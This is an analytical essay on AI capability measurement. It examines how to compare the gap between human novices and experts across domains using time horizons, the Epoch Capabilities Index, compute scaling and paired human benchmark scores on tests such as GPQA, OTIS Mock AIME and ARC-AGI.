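A time horizon locates a model relative to skilled people's working time, but it doesn't give those people a position of their own. Suppose a task's length is the median time skilled workers need to finish it. A skilled worker given eight hours per task will finish about half of the eight-hour tasks, so the worker's time horizon is eight hours. With a 40-hour limit, it becomes 40 hours, because it reflects the time allowed rather than the worker's skill.

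The distance between a novice and an expert could still be meaningful if novices were only slower. A novice who takes five times as long as an expert would have a time horizon of 1.6 hours under the eight-hour limit and 8 hours under the 40-hour limit. The expert's horizon is five times the novice's in both cases, which Ho and colleagues' formula converts to ln(5)/3.69 = 0.44 units of capability.

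On many tasks, though, novices never finish, however long they have. Sorting a large archive of labelled photographs and finding a subtle fault in a compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) might each take a skilled person four hours. A beginner could sort the photographs in five hours but might never find the fault. Both tasks have the same length on METR's scale, but only the second separates novices from experts.

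Romero and colleagues point out that METR's human sample is very specific, and that a different group of professionals could take more or less time on the same tasks. To place novices and experts on this scale, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks with the same time limits, and record both who failed and how long the others took.

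## Comparing the width of the human range across domains

Suppose experts are two units ahead of novices on a scale of scientific knowledge and also two units ahead on a scale of puzzle solving. The human range may still be wider in one domain than in the other, because each scale has its own unit. Comparing the widths requires a way to convert between the units.

### A separate unit for every axis

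In a fit with several axes, we can double every ability on the puzzle axis and halve every loading on it without changing any prediction. If experts were 2 units ahead on both puzzles and science, they would then be 4 units ahead on puzzles and still 2 units ahead on science.

Fitting programs usually set each axis's unit by convention, often by making the typical spread of test-takers equal to 1. This doesn't make the axes comparable, because nearly all the test-takers are AI models. If models differ greatly in scientific knowledge but only slightly in puzzle solving, one unit is a much larger difference in knowledge than in puzzle solving. Adding a few models with very little scientific knowledge could shrink the human range on that axis, even if no more people took a test.

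### Possible yardsticks

A comparison between domains needs a yardstick that exists in both of them. There are four main candidates.

| Yardstick | Width of the human range | Assumption when comparing domains |
|---|---|---|
| Model-to-model jump | Multiple of the distance between two named models | The jump was equally large in both domains |
| Frontier progress | Months from matching novices to matching experts | Models improved at the same pace in both domains |
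| Training compute | Factor by which compute must grow if the recipe stays the same | Extra compute helps equally in both domains, or we know how much it helps in each |
| Rarity | Share of the population that reaches each level | The same share means the same level of skill in every domain |

The first three yardsticks measure the human range by the progress of AI models. If developers neglect a domain, models take longer to get from novice to expert level in it, and the human range looks wide. The result can still be useful, for example to an employer who wants to know how many months there are to prepare, even if part of that time reflects developers' priorities.

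If the width of the human range is measured by rarity, it is the same in every domain whenever the same percentiles define the groups. Rarity is therefore more useful for choosing which groups to compare than for measuring width. Comparing crowd workers with chemists in one domain and good mathematics students with the best ones in another would mix differences between the domains with differences between the groups.

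### The one-axis range in months and compute

In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's one-axis fit, Domain Experts are 1.99 units above average people and 1.99 units below Top Performers. The crossing dates are also evenly spaced, 29 months apart, but only because the lab read them all off one straight line.

Ho and colleagues' formula, with its average k of 0.168, converts 1.99 units to a compute factor of exp(1.99/0.168), or about 140,000 (5.1 orders of magnitude). The k from the Llama 2 family gives 4.3 orders of magnitude, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives 7.2.

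These figures are too high because they mix two units. Ho and colleagues estimated k on a scale anchored to WinoGrande, but the lab's scale is anchored to ScienceQA.

Models that appear in both fits can be used to convert between their units. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 are 0.98 units apart in the original fit and about 1.27 apart in the lab's, so one of the lab's units equals about 0.77 original units. The distance from average people to Domain Experts, 1.99 in the lab's units, is therefore about 1.54 in the original units.

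The pace of frontier progress gives a second conversion rate. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, 29 months of progress equals 1.33 units. The table shows the width in orders of magnitude of compute for each version.

| Width in original units | k = 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | k = 0.168 (average) | k = 0.20 (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 (no correction) | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.54 (from the two models) | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
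| 1.33 (from the pace of the frontier) | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

At the average k, the compute factor falls from 140,000 to about 9,300 with the first correction and 2,700 with the second. The choice of unit therefore matters about as much as the choice of k.

Both corrections are rough. The lab says only that Claude 3 Opus is just above Skilled Generalists, who are at 1.54. If it is at 1.60, the width is 4.2 orders of magnitude instead of 4.0. The second correction compares two different trend lines, since Ho and colleagues used only record-setting models and the lab used the three best at each date. The 95% confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' pace alone allows 2.8 to 4.2 orders of magnitude at the average k.

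A single conversion factor may also be too simple. In data that Epoch AI published for an earlier edition of its index, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 is 15% of the gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5, compared with 21% in the lab's fit. Some of this difference could come from different versions of Gemini or different data, but removing eight benchmarks probably changed the models' relative spacing as well as the unit.

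By Ho and colleagues' estimates, better recipes contribute about 0.72 of the 1.33 units over 29 months. Developers would then need only about 40 times as much compute, instead of 2,700 times as much, to take models from the average person's level to the expert's.

The corrected width of 1.54 units is about one and a half times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or roughly 36 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced 15 points a year after April 2024, a rate that covers this distance in 29 months. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, it would take 54 months. Models could therefore take much longer to cross the human range in one domain than in another of equal width, if they crossed the first before 2024 and the second afterwards.

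### Pairs of human scores on one benchmark

The one-axis fit combines all its benchmarks, so it can't show whether the human range is wider in one domain than in another. A more direct method uses a single benchmark that both a weaker and a stronger group have taken:

width in ECI points = (logit of the stronger group's score − logit of the weaker group's score) / slope

When both groups take the same benchmark, its difficulty cancels out of the width, so only its slope matters. If they had taken different benchmarks, an error in either benchmark's difficulty would change the width. The data for the lab's one-axis and four-axis fits contain five pairs that are complete enough to try this comparison.

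| Benchmark | Weaker group | Stronger group | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | Average rater, 67.7% | Best raters, 94.4% | 2.1 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Average student in a mathematics programme, 53% | Top student, 93% | 2.5 |
| ARC-AGI | Crowd workers, 77% | STEM graduates, 98% | 2.7 |
| GPQA biology (full set) | PhD-level outsiders, 43% | PhD-level biologists, 66.7% | 1.0 |
| GPQA chemistry (full set) | PhD-level outsiders, 31% | PhD-level chemists, 72% | 1.7 |

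ARC-AGI is the only one of these with a slope in Epoch AI's worked example. Dividing 2.7 by that slope, 0.21, gives a width of nearly 13 ECI points, or about 11 months at 14 points a year. But if each score came from 100 answers, the ends of the two confidence intervals would give widths from 4 to 26 points.

The other slope in that example is WeirdML's 0.08. The 2.1-logit gap on BIG-Bench Hard would equal 26 points at WeirdML's slope and 10 points at ARC-AGI's steeper slope. The gap on OTIS Mock AIME would equal 31 and 12 points at the same two slopes. Although OTIS has the larger gap in logits, the human range would be more than twice as wide on BIG-Bench Hard as on OTIS if BIG-Bench Hard had WeirdML's slope and OTIS had ARC-AGI's.

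### The OTIS range in several units

For OTIS Mock AIME, we can estimate the slope from Epoch AI's table of models' ECI values and scores. DeepSeek-R1 has an ECI of 138.0 and scored 53%, the same as the average student. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% with an ECI of 144.3, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 91% with an ECI of 149.6. No model in the table reached the top student's score of 93%.

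The slope is about 0.25 if we compare DeepSeek-R1 with o3 and 0.19 if we compare it with GPT-5. The width from the average student to the top student is therefore between 10 and 13 points. This is 0.42 to 0.55 in Ho and colleagues' units, or 12 to 26 times as much compute at the average k.

We can also skip the ECI and compare the students directly with two models on the same test:

width in model jumps = human gap in logits / model gap in logits

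Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 87%, a gap of 4.5 logits. The students' gap of 2.5 logits is 0.55 times as large. We don't need to estimate the benchmark's slope, because it cancels out of this ratio. To compare the ratio with one from another domain, we would need the same two models' scores there, and neither model could be at the floor or the ceiling.

Release dates provide another check that doesn't require a slope or a logit. Models passed the average student on OTIS between September 2024, when o1-mini scored 47%, and December, when o1 scored 73%. In August 2025, GPT-5 was still two percentage points short of the top student. Going from the average student to the top student therefore took more than seven months, which is consistent with the 9 to 11 months implied by a gap of 10 to 13 ECI points and progress of 14 points a year.

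The agreement is encouraging, but the range runs only from good students to one excellent student. Even the weaker group are teenagers training for mathematics competitions. A range that started with average adults would be wider, probably much wider.

The stronger score on BIG-Bench Hard has a similar problem because it is a maximum. If raters' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of 10 raters is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, so testing more people would widen the range even if human ability stayed the same. The highest scores on different tasks may also come from different raters, in which case no individual scored 94.4% overall.

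### Pairs that can't be used

GPQA Diamond and MMLU each have two human scores, but neither pair can be used to measure the width of the human range. People outside the field scored below chance on GPQA Diamond, and the expert score on MMLU is an estimate. MATH also has two human scores, but they come from only two students.

Some pairs compare individuals with groups. On CommonsenseQA 2, people averaged 90.3% and a majority vote scored 94.1%, so the gap reflects the benefit of voting. The ARC-AGI-2 pair compares an average test-taker with a panel.

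Other benchmarks have usable scores for only one human group. The WMDP tests of weapons-related biology and chemistry have scores for PhD-level specialists but not for novices, and GeoBench has only a top player's score. Testing novices on WMDP would be an inexpensive way to add two domains, although many might score close to chance.

### Biology and chemistry on GPQA

The GPQA pairs are the best matched. In both subjects, the weaker group has PhD-level training in another field, the stronger group is made up of specialists, and each question has four options.

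After a correction for guessing, the gap is 1.4 logits in biology and 3.0 in chemistry. The chemistry figure is imprecise because the outsiders' 31% is close to chance. The gap would be 2.5 if their true score were three percentage points higher, and 3.7 if it were three points lower. Either would still be wider than the biology gap, assuming the biology scores are right.

This comparison covers only part of the human range, since people with PhDs in other sciences are far from average. It also depends on the questions. GPQA's writers aimed for questions that outsiders couldn't answer even with a search engine, and they may have succeeded more often in chemistry. That would widen the chemistry gap even if chemists' overall advantage over outsiders were no larger than biologists'.

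### The same gap in different amounts of compute

Converting these gaps to compute requires knowing how much compute helps in each domain. The Llama 2 family offers a simple test, because Llama 2-70B used ten times as much training compute as Llama 2-7B. The GSM8K scores below come from Epoch AI and the others from Ruan and colleagues. None of the scores is corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-70B | Logits gained from 10 times the compute | Compute factor for a gap of 2 logits |
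|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17% | 70% | 2.43 | 7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.8% | 69.8% | 1.09 | 70 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 29.9% | 1.07 | 75 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.7% | 87.3% | 0.68 | 880 |

If experts were 2 logits ahead of novices on each of these benchmarks, a developer using the Llama 2 recipe would need 7 times as much compute to cross the gap in school mathematics and 880 times as much in common sense. A single k does not capture this difference. Ho and colleagues' k describes general capability, so applying it to mathematics alone could greatly overstate the width of the human range there in compute.

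The ranking of these four benchmarks may also be specific to Llama 2. Training on more mathematical or programming text could change how much each score rises with compute. Further compute might help much less in a domain where a developer has already used most of the useful text. For now, any comparison of human ranges measured in compute should name the model family as well as the domain.

### Epoch AI's indices for single domains

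Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes capability indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only its scores in that domain. A model needs scores on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them in a separate fit before it calculates the cybersecurity index.

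This method makes every domain appear to progress at the same overall pace. Suppose models gain 10 points on the general ECI while their logits rise by 2 on a mathematics benchmark and by 1 on a software benchmark. The general fit gives the mathematics benchmark a slope of 0.2 and the software benchmark a slope of 0.1. Epoch AI uses those slopes to calculate the domain indices, so both indices rise by 10 points (2/0.2 in mathematics and 1/0.1 in software).

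The indices therefore can't show which domain progressed faster in the long run, as Epoch AI points out. They could still help compare how much AI progress the human range spans in each domain. If experts were 2 logits ahead of novices on both benchmarks, the human range would be 10 points wide in mathematics and 20 in software. Models would need twice as much general progress to cross the software range, but this wouldn't mean that software experts are twice as far ahead of novices in skill.

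The indices do show how models' strengths differ. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models tend to have a software index above their general ECI and a mathematics index below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within one point of their general ECI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a September 2026 finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

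These differences matter for the model-to-model yardstick because the ECI's two anchors, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5, come from different developers. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weak in mathematics for its general level and strong in software, the jump to GPT-5 was probably larger in mathematics. Using that jump as the unit would make the human range look narrower in mathematics than in software, even if models from a single developer crossed both ranges at the same speed. Two models from the same family would make a better yardstick, provided the developer's priorities didn't change between them.

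We can't reliably place any human group in the lab's data on either the mathematics or the software index. Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks contains MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, which all have human scores, but different people took each one. So no group meets the minimum of two mathematics benchmarks unless we treat different people as one test-taker, as the lab's tiers do.

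If we placed a group using only one benchmark, its position on the mathematics index would be essentially the same as on the general index, because both use the same difficulty and slope. The OTIS students' range would still be 10 to 13 points, and we would learn nothing new about mathematics.

The lab's data contain no human scores on software engineering benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot or GSO. The closest is the 72.4% that computer-science students scored on OSWorld, but OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and only one group took it. Comparing mathematics with software engineering would therefore require new tests of both novices and experts.

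### Does capability have a natural unit?

There is a good case that distances on a capability scale aren't meaningful even once we choose a unit, although this comparison has so far assumed they are. Benchmark scores can show that one test-taker is ahead of another, but the size of the gap comes largely from assuming a logistic curve.

To see how much depends on the curve, we can replace every capability with its exponential. If x = exp(capability) and d = exp(difficulty), the expected score becomes

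expected score = x^slope / (x^slope + d^slope)

This formula is about as simple as the original and predicts exactly the same scores, but it puts very different distances between the groups. On the lab's scale, average people are at 0.55, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. On the new scale, they are at 1.7, 12.7 and 92.8. The gap between experts and top performers equals the gap between average people and experts on the lab's scale, but is more than seven times as wide on the new one.

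An exponential transformation stretches the top of the scale more than the bottom, so it can change which of two ranges is wider. Changing the anchor benchmark can't do this, because it stretches all distances equally. If benchmarks can also have curves of different shapes, many other scales fit the data equally well, and the data determine only the order of the test-takers.

The width of the human range depends just as much on the choice of measure. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. If that relation held everywhere, one human range of 10 points might run from one-minute tasks to four-minute tasks, and another from four-hour tasks to sixteen-hour tasks. Both ranges are equally wide in ECI points, but in time horizon one is 3 minutes wide and the other is 12 hours wide. Neither measure is wrong,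 and we can't tell from the scores which one is closer to what we mean by capability.

Even with a perfectly chosen curve, the scale would measure only how well test-takers answer benchmark questions, not how well they do the work those questions represent.

The best reply is that some comparisons need only the order of the test-takers. The month when a model first outscored novices on a benchmark and the month when a model first outscored experts are the same on the original scale and the exponential one. The time between them measures the width of the human range in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

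Forecasts don't share this advantage because they depend on the choice of scale. The lab got its October 2027 date for Top Performers by extending a straight line, which would be curved on the other scale.

### Comparisons that hold under several yardsticks

The order of the test-takers can also show that one human range is wider than another when one range contains the other. Suppose models passed novices in domain A at the start of 2022 and experts at the start of 2024, and crossed the whole human range in domain B during the first half of 2023. The range in A is then wider in months, in ECI points, and on any other scale on which the frontier only moves forward, because crossing A includes all the progress needed to cross B and more.

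If the dates don't overlap this way, which range is wider can depend on whether we measure in months or points. Suppose models instead crossed B between January 2025 and April 2026. The range in A is still wider in months, at 24 against 15. But Epoch AI estimates that models gained 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards, which makes A 16 points wide and B 19.

On the ECI, for example, the OTIS range runs from about 138 to somewhere between 148 and 151, and the ARC-AGI range runs from about 151 to 164. Because one range starts roughly where the other ends, even perfect measurements wouldn't give a ranking by width that holds on every scale. The current width estimates, 10 to 13 points for OTIS and nearly 13 for ARC-AGI, are too close to rank even in ECI points.

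For BIG-Bench Hard and OTIS, the ranking can reverse when we change the assumed slopes. The four-axis fit doesn't help us compare science with abstract puzzles either. It places every model since 2023 above all the human tiers on the science axis, so we can't tell how long models took to get from passing novices to passing experts.

The comparison between biology and chemistry on GPQA is the most promising. The biologists' range, 43% to 66.7%, lies inside the chemists' range, 31% to 72%. If the two sets of questions are about equally hard for models, improving models enter the chemists' range before the biologists' and leave it later. The human range on these questions is then wider in chemistry, whether we measure it in percentage points, logits or months, and also in compute if the models share a training recipe.

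The comparison can still work if models score differently on the two sets, within limits. When models reach 31% in chemistry, their biology score has to be below 43%, so biology can be up to 12 percentage points ahead. When they reach 66.7% in biology, their chemistry score has to be below 72%, so chemistry can be up to about 5 points ahead. Anyone with models' scores by subject and release date could check both conditions without testing more people.
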